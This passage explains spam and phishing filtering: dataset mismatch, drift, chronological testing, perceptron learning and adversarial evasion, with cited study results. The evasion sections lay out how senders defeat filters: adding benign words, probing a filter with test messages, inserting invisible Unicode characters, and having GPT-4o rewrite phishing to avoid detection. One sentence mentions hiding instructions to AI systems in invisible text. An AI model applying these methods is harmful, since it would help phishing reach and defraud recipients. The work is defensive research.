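DataPhish is an imperfect substitute for an organisation's mail, since three of every four messages in it are language-model rewrites of the fourth. Splitting the collection at random can also inflate a detector's results, because versions of the same email can end up in both the training and test sets. In an earlier version of the work, 2,211 of the 2,300 test emails had another version in the training set. The detector's recall was 99.7% on those emails and only 82.1% on the rest. For the results above, the researchers kept all versions of an email on the same side of the split. The finding about legitimate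 mail is fairly convincing because the experiments with the three older sources do not involve DataPhish and suggest the same cause.

### When borrowed training mail works

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues got a much better result with Ling-Spam. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a version designed to resist spammers' tricks on it, then tested both on a second collection of 642 legitimate and 789 spam messages. The proportion of spam differed so much between the two collections that the researchers left the base rate out of the calculation. Both filters did only slightly worse than filters trained on the second collection.

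This is evidence that a filter can work on mail from a different source than its training mail, but it's limited. The researchers did not publish figures for this test. The legitimate messages in the second collection were about conferences and jobs, which also come up on academic mailing lists, so the two sets of legitimate mail may have been quite similar. When Hakim and colleagues trained detectors on Ling-Spam and tested them on the more varied mail in the SpamAssassin and CEAS collections, even the better conventional detector blocked more than half of the legitimate messages.

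Moving from varied mail to narrower mail caused less trouble. Detectors trained with the broad CEAS mail stayed within the 1% limit on both of the other older sources, and the better conventional detector blocked at most 0.3% of the legitimate messages. Detectors trained on DataPhish also stayed within the limit, on average, when Hakim and colleagues tested them on the older mail. But CEAS mail was not varied enough to prepare the conventional detectors for DataPhish, where they blocked about one legitimate message in ten. Even a supplier that collects varied legitimate mail can't know in advance whether a particular customer's mail will resemble it.

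### Do language models escape the problem?

A large language model can classify mail without any labelled examples. The operator describes the task in a prompt, adds the email and asks for a verdict. Since nobody trains the model on labelled mail for this purpose, it might seem not to need a representative sample.

Some of the evidence supports this. Hakim and colleagues tested the openly available model gpt-oss-120b with thresholds from the same three older sources. Its false positive rate on DataPhish was 0.7% to 1.3%, even with the Ling-Spam threshold, but it caught only 44% to 66% of the phishing. Llama 3.3 70B did better, with a recall of 83.7% and a false positive rate of 0.2% at a fixed cut-off. None of the trained detectors did nearly as well under mismatch. But Llama took 4.6 seconds per email, compared with 0.2 seconds for CyberCane running locally, and the service that ran it had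 to receive the text of every message. The choice of cut-off also still mattered, since gpt-oss-120b blocked 6.0% to 8.4% of the legitimate mail at its own fixed cut-off.

Language models also learn from a sample, a very large one of mostly public text. If it includes public mail collections, a test on those collections partly measures what the model remembers. In a later revision of *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) checked for this with 3,000 emails from public collections and 300 from private inboxes. They also had a language model write six variants of each email. Qwen-2.5-72B was noticeably less accurate on the private emails than on the public ones, which the researchers took as a strong sign that it had seen the public emails in training. Gemini-3.1-Pro was about equally accurate on both.

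The private emails might have been harder for the weaker model. Either way, Qwen did worse on private mail than one would have predicted from its score on public mail.

Both models were poor at telling spam from legitimate mail. Given only the subject and body, Gemini correctly labelled 29% of the spam and Qwen 25%, and both labelled most of the rest as legitimate. Adding the sender, links and attachment names improved their detection of phishing but lowered the share of spam they labelled correctly to 25% and 19%. The right label can depend on the recipient, as Toth and colleagues point out, and the model has no information about what a particular recipient wants.

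The base rate affects language models as it does any other classifier. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3. On 2,000 emails, half of them phishing, the models were between 88% and 95% accurate. On 200 emails with 10% phishing, recall averaged 91% over three kinds of prompt, but precision averaged only 68%, so about a third of the blocked emails were legitimate. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o caught all the phishing with a precision of 76%, which implies a false positive rate of about 3.5%. If only 1% of the mail were phishing, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 22%.

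These figures are rough. The 10% test contained only 20 phishing emails, and some of the published recalls, such as 87.5%, are impossible with that number. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may do better.

Hasan and colleagues also had emails translated into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. With 170 legitimate emails in each language, Claude Sonnet 4's false positive rate rose from 2.4% in English to an average of 24.1% in the other three. GPT-4o's rose from 10.0% to 13.7% and Grok-3's from 24.1% to 43.3%. A company would choose Claude Sonnet 4 based on the English results, but if its staff wrote in the other languages, GPT-4o would block less of their legitimate mail.

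## When mail changes over time

A filter that works well for a mailbox at first may not work well a few months later. Spammers find new things to sell, old scams go out of fashion, and mailbox owners change jobs. Researchers use the term "drift" for distribution shift that builds up over time. Much of it would happen even if spammers never reacted to filters.

### How much mail changed in 2002

Fawcett estimated how the share of spam varied from week to week in 2002. He combined the spam in another man's archive, which averaged 146 messages a week, with his own saved legitimate mail, which averaged 12. The weekly share of spam averaged about 92% and ranged from about 67% to 99%. If the true share had been constant, the weekly figure would usually have stayed within about four points of the average, so most of the variation was real. The average share is artificial, however, because nobody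 received this mixture of mail.

While comparing spam filters, Kristian Eide recorded all his own mail for a month, and the daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90%.

Some changes in mail had causes unrelated to the recipients. In 2002, many unprotected mail servers came online in Asia, mainly Korea and China. Spammers sent mail through them, and spam surged worldwide. Some internet providers briefly blocked all email from certain Asian countries.

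Swings of this size can change the word-counting filter's decisions. A message with "click" and "thanks" has a spam probability of 0.47 on a day when 32% of the mail is spam and 0.94 on a day when 90% is. With a threshold of 0.9, it belongs in the inbox on the first day and in quarantine on the second. Fawcett suggests estimating the current share of spam from an average that gives recent days more weight, but he calls the best method an open question.

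The words in spam changed too. Fawcett tested whether each word appeared unusually often in a given week of the 2002 archive. "Nigeria", "lagos", "assistance" and "beneficiary" all surged in week 18, when a wave of messages asked for help moving money out of a Nigerian bank account. Before that scam, words such as "assistance" had been poor predictors of spam. After the police arrested the people responsible, this kind of spam declined quickly, although others later copied the idea. In April 2003, spammers advertised "Iraq's Most Wanted" playing cards so heavily that the *New York Times* reported on it. The campaign soon faded, and few of its distinctive words were still useful for detecting spam a few months later.

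Other words, such as "free" and "click", came and went throughout the year, and "christmas" surged near its end. Old schemes can also return. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (Bhowmick and Hazarika, 2016) describes a 2013 revival of spam that promotes cheap shares so that the sender can sell them at a profit. It cites a security company's report that such messages made up half of all spam on some days.

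### Testing in time order

A test on randomly chosen messages hides most of this change. Cormack points out that tenfold cross-validation, for example, assumes that spam's characteristics stay the same over time.

Suppose a one-year archive has 1,000 spam messages for each month, of which 300 come from a campaign that lasts only that month and 700 are ordinary spam that continues all year. Suppose also that a filter catches 98% of the ordinary spam, 98% of spam from campaigns it has trained on, and half of the spam from a new campaign. If an engineer shuffles the archive and holds back a tenth for testing, the training set contains about 270 messages from every campaign, and the measured recall is 98%. If she instead trains on January to November and tests on December, the December campaign is new to the filter, and the measured recall is 83.6%.

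The shuffled test overstates recall because it lets the filter train on messages sent after the ones it classifies. For example, it may classify a message from early March after training on later messages from the same campaign, which a filter in use would not have had. A chronological split, in which every training message is older than every test message, removes that advantage.

The December figure is for a filter that learns nothing during December, so it is too pessimistic for one that updates every day. It also depends on a single month's mail. The engineer can get a steadier estimate by testing on each month in turn, always training on the months before it.

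Cormack does not think researchers should discard results from cross-validation. Every experiment simplifies something, and researchers should run further experiments to measure how much the simplification matters. For years, a lack of reliably dated email made this difficult. Fawcett knew of no collection of personal email arranged by date, and he warned that the messages in several standard collections, including Spambase, had no reliable dates.

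### How quickly filters go out of date

Li and colleagues could test for drift because each spam text message in their collection came from a dated post on Twitter or Weibo. They trained four versions of a classifier on the messages available by the end of 2012, 2015, 2018 and 2021, respectively. The first two versions used only the older public collections. The table shows each version's recall on those collections and on spam posted in the first quarter of later years.

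| Trained on messages up to | 2012 collection | 2015 collection | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 99.0% | 62.6% | 77.7% | 60.3% | 82.6% | 71.0% | 78.1% |
| 2015 | 97.9% | 88.7% | 68.4% | 52.3% | 73.5% | 66.2% | 70.3% |
| 2018 | 98.1% | 89.5% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.3% |
| 2021 | 97.1% | 88.2% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 100% |

The 2012 version did much worse on later spam, and much of the loss looks like a mismatch between sources. Age is probably not the main reason, although Li and colleagues conclude that classifiers age significantly and need regular retraining. The 2012 version's recall was lower on the 2015 collection than on spam from 2023, and the 2015 version, despite its newer training data, caught less of the later spam than the 2012 version did. Both versions had trained on small collections. The 2012 collection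 contained only English spam, whereas the later posts came from two social networks and included spam in dozens of languages.

The 2018 version is a better test of the effect of time alone, because its training data included posts from the same two networks. The 2021 version caught all the spam, so retraining helped, but the 2018 version still caught 98.3% of it after more than four years.

These figures don't measure how well the filter handled legitimate messages, which had no comparable dates. A filter can have high recall and still be poor, as happened in the same researchers' balanced test.

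*AURA* describes a detector for malicious email and spam that first examines the links in a message. If the links leave it uncertain, or if there are none, a small language model reads the text. The main measure is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The detector was trained on eight collections and had an F1 score of 0.986 on a random fifth of their messages, which had been held back for testing. It did worse on two outside collections that cover 2015 to 2025. It scored 0.950 on a collection of phishing and legitimate mail, a drop of 3.6 points, and 0.944 on one that used spam sent to addresses set up as traps, a drop of 4.2 points.

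Changes in spam cannot explain all of that fall in F1, because roughly half of it came from the detector blocking more legitimate mail. Each outside collection had equal numbers of legitimate and malicious messages, so the published precision and recall imply that the detector blocked about 5.5% of the legitimate mail in one and 6.5% in the other, compared with about 1.6% on the original test. The legitimate mail in both outside collections came from Enron and dates from the early 2000s. The extra false positives are surprising because one of the eight training collections, from the 2005 TREC evaluation, also contained Enron mail.

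Recall depends only on the malicious messages, so it gives a clearer picture of how they changed.

| Year | Recall on phishing | Recall on trapped spam |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 97.4% | 95.2% |
| 2016 | 97.8% | 92.6% |
| 2017 | 99.3% | 94.1% |
| 2018 | 97.7% | 97.5% |
| 2019 | 98.1% | 92.8% |
| 2020 | 95.3% | 95.9% |
| 2021 | 95.6% | 95.0% |
| 2022 | 94.6% | 96.5% |
| 2023 | 94.7% | 93.3% |
| 2024 | 91.0% | 94.8% |
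| 2025 | 91.3% | 93.1% |

The detector missed 0.7% of the phishing from 2017 and about 9% of the phishing from 2024 and 2025. On trapped spam, recall rose and fell without a clear trend, and the F1 score was lowest in 2019. *AURA* suggests that phishing became harder to detect because attackers used more legitimate-looking web addresses and wrote messages with the help of language models. That is plausible, but the researchers did not test it. The decline could also reflect changes in which messages the collector received or kept.

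### How much old mail to keep

The usual response to drift is to retrain the filter on recent mail. Someone then has to decide how far back to go.

Suppose the running filter learned its counts during the playing-card campaign, when "cards" appeared in 100 of 1,000 spam messages and 5 of 1,000 legitimate ones, a ratio of 20. After the campaign, "cards" appears in only 5 of every 1,000 messages of either kind, so the correct ratio is 1. The filter still gives an invitation to a game of cards a spam probability of 0.95 and blocks it. If the filter keeps all its old counts, it needs almost 1,400 more messages of each kind before the probability falls below 0.9. If it uses only the latest 1,000 messages of each kind, it needs about 580.

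A shorter window of recent mail removes outdated evidence faster, but it also leaves fewer examples. A rough formula for the error combines both effects:

error ≈ √(d/w) + wΔ

Here w is the number of recent messages in the window, and d is the complexity of the rules the filter can learn, measured by their VC dimension. The drift Δ is the share of mail on which the correct rule changes with each new message. The first term is the error from a limited sample, and the second is the error from old labels. The correct rule may have changed on as much as wΔ of the mail since the oldest message in the window arrived.

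Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window:

w = (√d / 2Δ)<sup>2/3</sup>

For d = 100 and Δ = 0.00001, this is about 6,300 messages.

| Window | Sampling term | Drift term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 messages | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 6,300 messages | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 20,000 messages | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The formula drops the constants in front of each term, so 6,300 messages is not a reliable window size for a real filter. The formula is more useful for comparisons. If drift is ten times slower, the best window is about 4.6 times longer. With the best window, the error is proportional to the cube root of dΔ, so drift must be eight times slower to halve the error.

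No method can cope with unlimited drift. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts by Minimizing Disagreements*, studied a learner that receives random examples from one fixed distribution while the correct rule gradually changes. For rules that separate two classes with a straight line, or its equivalent in d dimensions, they proved that no algorithm, even with unlimited computing power, can keep its chance of a mistake down to ε if the drift is faster than a constant times ε²/d. Halving the acceptable error therefore cuts this limit on drift to a quarter.

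The window formula sets a stricter limit on drift, proportional to ε³/d, because its sampling error shrinks more slowly as the window grows. In Helmbold and Long's setting, some rule labels every message correctly at any given moment, so the sampling error can shrink roughly as d/w instead of √(d/w). Minimising d/w + wΔ then gives a limit proportional to ε²/d. Real mail is closer to the case the window formula covers, because messages with the same features can have different labels.

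Helmbold and Long's earlier paper, *Tracking Drifting Concepts Using Random Examples* (1991), gives a general method that nearly reaches the limit but takes too much computation to be practical. Their 1994 paper includes an efficient method that tolerates drift of about ε²/d², again leaving out constants and a logarithm. If d is 100, the drift it tolerates is a hundred times slower than the limit.

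Both the limit and the window formula assume gradual change. The spam of 2002 combined lasting topics, seasonal ones and sudden campaigns, and no single window suits all three. A window of a few weeks works well for "cards", but it discards useful evidence about "free" and drops the evidence about "christmas" long before the next December.

### Learning from each mistake

A filter can also learn continuously, without a separate training set. In online learning, it classifies each message, receives the correct label and adjusts its rule before classifying the next.

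The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the 1950s, is one of the simplest online methods. A perceptron for the words "free" and "meeting" has a weight for each word and a constant, all starting at zero. It adds the constant to the weights of the words present in a message and marks the message as spam if the total is above zero. When it misses a spam message, it adds 1 to the constant and to the weight of each word present. When it marks a legitimate message as spam, it subtracts 1 instead. It changes nothing after a correct decision.

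Here is what it does with the ten messages from the first section.

| Message | Words present | Label | Total | Result | "free", "meeting", constant afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | free | spam | 0 | mistake | 1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | free | spam | 2 | correct | 1, 0, 1 |
| 3 | free | spam | 2 | correct | 1, 0, 1 |
| 4 | meeting | legitimate | 1 | mistake | 1, −1, 0 |
| 5 | meeting | legitimate | −1 | correct | 1, −1, 0 |
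| 6 | neither | legitimate | 0 | correct | 1, −1, 0 |
| 7 | free | spam | 1 | correct | 1, −1, 0 |
| 8 | both | spam | 0 | mistake | 2, 0, 1 |
| 9 | both | legitimate | 3 | mistake | 1, −1, 0 |
| 10 | neither | legitimate | 0 | correct | 1, −1, 0 |

After two mistakes, the perceptron has learned the two-word rule, which marks a message as spam if it contains "free" but not "meeting". If that rule were always right, there would be a limit on the number of mistakes the perceptron could ever make:

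mistakes ≤ (R/γ)²

The features of each message, including a 1 for the constant, are squared and added up, and R is the square root of the largest sum. The margin γ (gamma) describes how clearly some fixed set of weights separates the two classes. It is the smallest distance between zero and any message's total when the weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1.

The proof compares the perceptron's weights with that fixed set:

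1. Multiply each of the perceptron's weights by the corresponding fixed weight and add the results. Each mistake raises this sum by at least γ, so after M mistakes it is at least Mγ.
2. Each mistake raises the sum of the squares of the perceptron's weights by at most R². After M mistakes, the square root of that sum is at most R√M.
3. The first quantity can never exceed the second. Therefore Mγ ≤ R√M, and M ≤ (R/γ)².

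For the two-word rule, a message with both words gives R = √3. Weights of 2 for "free" and −2 for "meeting", with a constant of −1, separate the classes with a margin of 1/3 after scaling. The perceptron therefore makes at most 27 mistakes, however many messages it processes.

Learning can work even when the distribution of mail is unstable. If one rule continues to separate spam from legitimate mail and the feedback is correct, the total number of mistakes is limited. The proof does not depend on the distribution, so the limit holds even if the share of spam jumps from 32% to 90% overnight, or if one kind of message disappears for a year and then returns.

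Unlike the guarantee from a representative sample, this one does not give the probability of a mistake on the next message, and the mistakes could all come in the same week. It also depends heavily on having a rule that separates spam from legitimate mail. Messages 8 and 9 have the same features and opposite labels, so the perceptron makes at least one mistake on each such pair, however long it has been learning. New campaigns weaken the guarantee too. If each campaign has its own telltale word, one set of weights may still separate all the mail, but the margin shrinks and the limit on mistakes grows roughly in proportion to the number of campaigns.

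Helmbold and Long allow the correct rule to change but assume that the mix of messages stays fixed. The perceptron bound holds even when the mix changes, as long as the rule stays fixed. If both could change without limit, the filter might mislabel every message, and no learner could prevent this.

### The feedback that online filters need

The TREC spam track, the public evaluations of spam filters described earlier, tested online learning on a large scale. *AURA* lists 92,189 messages in the 2005 collection, 37,822 in 2006 and 75,419 in 2007. Between 57% and 67% of the messages were spam.

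The low error rates on the 2005 collection, which includes the Enron mail, are historical, but they are good evidence that a filter can keep up with changing mail if it gets the correct label after every message.

Few users give a filter complete and accurate corrections. In Cormack's account, users report mistakes mainly when reporting is easy and they think it will help. They also mislabel messages. One researcher carefully labelled the same 1,900 messages twice and gave three of them a different label the second time. On a website where volunteers judged 92,186 messages, their answers differed from the official labels about 6.75% of the time. A wrong label can undo a useful correction to a perceptron, and the limit on how many mistakes it can make no longer applies if no rule it could learn fits all the labels.

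Unread quarantine folders can mislead a new filter, and they can also keep an existing filter relying on outdated evidence. After the playing-card campaign, the filter quarantines invitations to a game of cards. Unless someone checks the folder and marks those invitations as legitimate, the filter never gets the labels that would lower the ratio for "cards".

Late reports do less harm, but they can still let spam through. If a spammer sends 200 copies of a new message to a company within ten minutes and the first report arrives after an hour, all 200 may reach employees' inboxes. Cormack describes filters that wait to sort messages until the user opens the mail program, or that move messages after delivery when new information arrives. With either method, an employee who checks her mail in the afternoon can benefit from a report that a colleague made that morning.

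## How senders change their messages to pass a filter

Some changes in spam are attempts to beat a filter. In evasion, a sender alters a message so that an already trained filter lets it through. Dalvi and colleagues point out that methods for tracking drift account for mail changing over time, but not for changes that depend on the filter.

The word-counting filter calculates odds of 300 to 1 that a mortgage pitch containing the words "click" and "mortgage" is spam. To try to pass the filter, the spammer could add a line thanking the reader for a recent meeting.

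| Words present | Odds of spam | Probability | Decision at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| click, mortgage | 300 | 0.997 | spam |
| click, mortgage, thanks | 37.5 | 0.974 | spam |
| click, mortgage, thanks, meeting | 2.5 | 0.714 | inbox |

Spammers can add words like "thanks" and "meeting" to a message without changing the sales pitch. The filter learned that messages with these words are usually legitimate, which was true of its training mail because spammers had no reason to use them then. Removing "mortgage" is harder, because a spammer needs the word to sell mortgages.

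If every spammer added "thanks" while the base rate and legitimate mail stayed the same, the word would appear in all spam and 40% of legitimate mail. The correct ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail would then be 2.5, but the trained filter would still use 1/8.

A threshold of 0.9 protects legitimate mail but makes evasion easier. The filter still estimates that the altered pitch is more likely to be spam than not, but lets it through because the estimate is below 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter would block the pitch, and the spammer would have to add another ordinary word.

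### The cheapest disguise

Dalvi and colleagues describe the attacker mathematically. Each change to a message has a cost, such as making the pitch less effective, and getting a message past the filter brings a fixed gain. The gap is the amount by which the message's log-odds exceed the log-odds at the threshold. The attacker looks for the changes that

- have the lowest total cost, and
- lower the log-odds by at least the gap.

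If even the cheapest disguise costs more than the gain, the attacker leaves the message alone.

For the original mortgage pitch, the log-odds are 5.704 and the threshold is 2.197, so the gap is 3.507. Suppose the gain is 20 and the possible changes have these invented costs:

| Change | Fall in log-odds | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add "thanks" | 2.079 | 1 |
| Add "meeting" | 2.708 | 1 |
| Replace "click" with a word the filter does not know | 2.708 | 3 |
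| Leave out "mortgage" | 2.996 | 25 |

No single change lowers the log-odds enough to pass the filter. Adding both ordinary words lowers them by 4.787, which is enough, and has the lowest cost of any disguise that works, at 2. Leaving out "mortgage" is never worthwhile, because it costs more than the spammer gains by getting through.

Finding the exact best disguise for a spam email can take impractically long when there are thousands of words to consider and the attacker's penalty for using them varies. Rounding the log-odds makes the problem manageable. If every added word carries the same penalty, the attacker can add the words that most strongly suggest legitimate mail. In the researchers' experiments, working out such a disguise took less than 5 milliseconds per email.

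The experiment used the 481 spam messages in Ling-Spam to test the attack against a naive Bayes filter. The filter was set to treat blocking a legitimate message as 10 times as bad as missing a spam message. The attacker could add up to 20 words, add words totaling up to 200 characters, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms from a lexical database.

| Attack | Spam missed, out of 481 | Recall |
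|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 80.5% |
| Added words | 481 | 0% |
| Added words, limited by length | 477 | 0.8% |
| Synonyms | 408 | 15.2% |

After the attacker added words to the spam, the filter caught none of it. Its accuracy was still 83%, because most of the collection is legitimate mail, which the attacker did not change.

Swapping in synonyms worked less well than adding words, probably because most words have only a few synonyms, whereas the attacker could add any word in the filter's vocabulary. The comparison is inexact because the synonym test used a version of naive Bayes that counts repeated words, and Dalvi and colleagues published only one figure for unaltered mail. They also assigned every synonym swap the same penalty, although some swaps would damage a sales pitch more than others.

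Ling-Spam probably made the attack easier. Its legitimate messages all come from one linguistics list, so a few technical terms can be very strong evidence that a message is legitimate. A filter trained on more varied mail would have fewer such terms.

The attacker in this experiment also knew everything about the filter, including its word counts and threshold. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that this is unlikely in practice, though they think each side could make a rough guess about the other. The results therefore show what a fully informed attacker could do to a filter that does not adapt.

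### Learning about a filter from test messages

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studies an attacker who learns about the filter through experiments instead of knowing it fully in advance. The attacker can send messages to a test account behind the filter and see which ones it blocks. The attacker starts with one spam message that the filter blocks and one legitimate message that it delivers.

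To find a word that affects the filter's decision, the attacker first turns the spam message into the legitimate one, changing one word at a time. The decision must change at some point, and the word that changes it is one the filter uses.

A complete picture of the filter can be very hard to get this way. When features are yes-or-no, as with the presence of a word, Lowd and Meek proved that even finding out whether a given word can ever affect the decision may take impractically many steps. But the attacker needs only one cheap disguise, and there is a fairly quick way to find one:

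1. Start with a message that gets through, and list the ways in which it differs from the spammer's ideal message.
2. Undo any of those changes that the message does not need to get through.
3. Look for any two changes that a single new one could replace, and make the swap if the message still gets through.
4. Repeat until neither step helps.

The search never ends with more than twice as many changes as the message needs to pass the filter. If fewer than half as many changes were enough, at least one of them would have to lower the score by more than the attacker's two weakest changes combined. The search would then have replaced those two changes with that one and continued.

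This guarantee applies to filters that add up a weight for each word, including naive Bayes, and it assumes that every change is equally bad for the spammer. That assumption fails if the spammer needs to keep a particular word, such as the product's name.

Lowd and Meek tested the method on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. One filter used naive Bayes and the other a maximum entropy model, which for two classes is the same as logistic regression. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each filter and each of three word lists.

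| Filter | Words the attacker could add or remove | Median changes | Median test messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 25,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random words | 31 | 23,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 10,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random words | 12 | 9,000 |

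The disguises were much shorter than the guarantee allows. More than half were at most 17% longer than the shortest possible disguise, and none was more than 1.5 times as long. Using a longer word list produced shorter disguises but took about ten times as many test messages.

Naive Bayes was harder to evade because it relied less on a few heavily weighted words. At least half of the disguises against it needed 23 or more changes, more than the 20 that Dalvi and colleagues allowed their attacker. But the two experiments used different thresholds. Lowd and Meek's filters blocked about 10% of legitimate mail, so a spam message's score had to drop further before the message could get through.

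The table leaves out failed attempts. The attacker never found a first word that mattered in 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of runs against the other filter. Lowd and Meek thought changing the subject line or starting with different messages would probably solve this.

A sender who plans to reach millions of people may find it worthwhile to send thousands of test messages to disguise one pitch. However, a provider could easily notice an account that receives 261,000 versions of the same message. The provider might also retrain the filter during the test, and Lowd and Meek leave open whether what an attacker learns would remain useful over time.

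However, they designed their method to be easy to analyse, and they say an attacker who knows something about spam could use far fewer messages. A spammer who installs a copy of a common filter, as many did with SpamAssassin, can run as many tests as they like without a provider noticing. But the copy is only a rough guide if the real filter has learned from its users' own mail.

### Evasion without testing

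A sender may not need to know anything about the filter. Hakim and colleagues tested CyberCane, their system that scores an email by its similarity to known phishing, on phishing emails to which they had added an equal length of text from legitimate ones. They did not adjust the added text to suit CyberCane.

CyberCane compares embeddings of whole emails instead of counting words, so adding ordinary text makes an email less similar to phishing. The effect depended on which older collection of legitimate mail the researchers used to set the threshold.

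| Source of the threshold | Recall before padding | Recall after padding | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin collection | 86.4% | 51.7% | 5.4% |
| CEAS | 78.4% | 24.9% | 1.4% |
| Ling-Spam | 94.7% | 85.4% | 26.9% |

The detector withstood padding best with the threshold from Ling-Spam, but that threshold also blocked more than a quarter of legitimate mail. As with the mortgage pitch, the threshold that blocked the least legitimate mail was the easiest to evade by padding. When the researchers scored each stretch of about 500 characters separately and used the highest score, recall after padding rose from 51.7% to 71.7% with the SpamAssassin threshold, because the added text could no longer dilute the part that resembled phishing.

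A sender can also take advantage of what a filter does not examine. With its published settings, the detector in *AURA* delivers an email without reading the text if it estimates from the links that the chance of spam is below about 11%. A spammer who knew this could get any text delivered by using harmless-looking links. *AURA* acknowledges this weakness but does not test how easily an attacker could exploit it.

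### Hiding words from the filter

Before a filter can count words, a program has to divide the text into words. This step is part of feature extraction, which turns a message into the properties that the filter measures. If a spammer writes "mortgage" in a way that people can read but the program cannot recognise, the filter cannot use the word as evidence.

Suppose hidden characters split "mortgage" into two strings that are new to the filter. Each string has a ratio of 1, so the odds that the pitch is spam fall from 300 to 15. If the spammer disguises "click" in the same way, the odds fall to 1 and the probability of spam to 0.5. The message gets through without any added words, and it looks normal to readers.

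Spammers have long used visible punctuation to get past filters, and in 2026 they used invisible characters on a large scale. On 3 September, Microsoft researchers described a phishing campaign that used Unicode tag characters, according to The Indian Express (2026). Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes tag characters that correspond to ordinary letters but are almost invisible on the screen. An invisible character in the middle of "funding" can make a filter read "fun" and "ding", while the recipient still sees "funding".

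Microsoft's email security product had been detecting about 21,000 cases a day. One day in February the number jumped to more than 1.3 million, and within four days it reached 2.5 million. It fell sharply in mid-May.

These are detections, so they do not show how many messages got past Microsoft's filters or anyone else's. But the number rose more than sixtyfold in a day, which is good evidence that spammers can adopt a trick suddenly. A filter trained on January's mail would have had few examples of it to learn from.

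People had previously used the same invisible characters to hide instructions to AI systems inside ordinary-looking text. Spammers used them to stop filters from recognising words that people could still read. Microsoft thought the spammers were mainly targeting the learned models in modern filters, rather than simple searches for forbidden words.

One response is to repair the text before the filter measures it. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a spelling corrector and a program that separates words that have run together. In its example, "settlment" becomes "settlement" and "travelagency" becomes "travel agency".

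Neither repair would fix "fun" and "ding", because both are correctly spelled words. A program that deletes the invisible characters before dividing the text would recover "funding". The right repair depends on the disguise. Correcting text too freely could also alter unusual names and technical terms in legitimate mail.

### Rewording by language models

A language model can change most of the words in an email without changing its message. *AURA* reports that Gmail's spam filter and SpamAssassin lost 8 to 9 points of F1, the measure that combines precision and recall, when language models rewrote phishing emails. Hakim and colleagues tested a quite different kind of rewriting and found that it made almost no difference to most detectors.

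The figure in *AURA* comes from *Next-Generation Phishing* (Afane, Wei and colleagues, 2024), which used 600 legitimate emails and 600 phishing emails from the Nazario collection, a long-running archive of real phishing. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the phishing emails in two ways. In the first, they told it to get past detectors, for example by avoiding urgent language and mentions of money. In the second, they also gave it three examples they had carefully written for that purpose.

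With the instructions alone, the F1 scores of Gmail and SpamAssassin each fell by about 2.4 points. With both the instructions and the examples, they fell by 8.0 and 8.1 points respectively, which is at the low end of the range in *AURA*.

The true losses may be larger, because the published tables appear to have two columns the wrong way round. GPT-4o rewrote only the phishing, so each detector's results on legitimate mail should have stayed the same. Instead, the column that stays the same is the one for correctly identified phishing. Swapping it with the column for correctly identified legitimate mail makes the totals add up and gives these figures for recall:

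| Detector | Original phishing | Rewritten from instructions | Rewritten from instructions and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 98.2% | 93.2% | 80.5% |
| Proofpoint, a commercial filter | 98.7% | 92.3% | 84.2% |
| SpamAssassin | 96.0% | 90.8% | 77.5% |
| Naive Bayes | 94.5% | 86.3% | 69.7% |
| Logistic regression | 94.8% | 85.8% | 76.7% |

On this reading, the F1 losses for Gmail and SpamAssassin were about 10 and 11 points.

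The examples did not always help. On a second collection, with 400 emails about financial scams, Gmail's recall after the same correction was 99% on the originals, about 88% on emails rewritten with instructions alone and 87% on those rewritten with examples. Both kinds of rewriting still got more phishing past every detector in both collections.

Hakim and colleagues trained their detectors on phishing emails written by people, then tested them on rewrites of other phishing emails and, for comparison, on new phishing emails written by people. Each detector had a threshold chosen to block about 1% of legitimate mail.

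| Detector | Recall on phishing by people | Recall on rewritten phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word frequencies | 89.8% | 91.7% |
| Logistic regression on embeddings | 91.6% | 92.6% |
| CyberCane | 87.6% | 87.7% |
| CyberCane's scoring rule with word frequencies | 44.0% | 27.2% |

Only the last detector did worse on the rewrites. It matches each email to known phishing emails that use many of the same words, so a paraphrase can easily defeat it. Embeddings are less sensitive to the exact wording. Logistic regression on word frequencies may have avoided this drop because it can combine evidence from many words without needing a close match to any one email.

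Both studies tested logistic regression on word frequencies, which lost about 18 points of recall in one study and none in the other, so the type of detector cannot explain why they disagree. The original emails probably do not explain it either, because about two-thirds of the phishing emails in Hakim and colleagues' test data belonged to groups that overlapped with the Nazario collection.

The purpose of the rewriting better explains the difference between the two studies. Afane and colleagues asked for emails that would get past detectors and named some of the features to remove. Hakim and colleagues describe their rewritten emails as paraphrases and say they have not tested attacks that adapt to their system, apart from padding. A paraphrase may replace "urgent" with "time-sensitive", which still pressures the reader, while a rewrite designed for evasion removes the pressure. The studies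 also used different thresholds and training mail, which may explain part of the difference.

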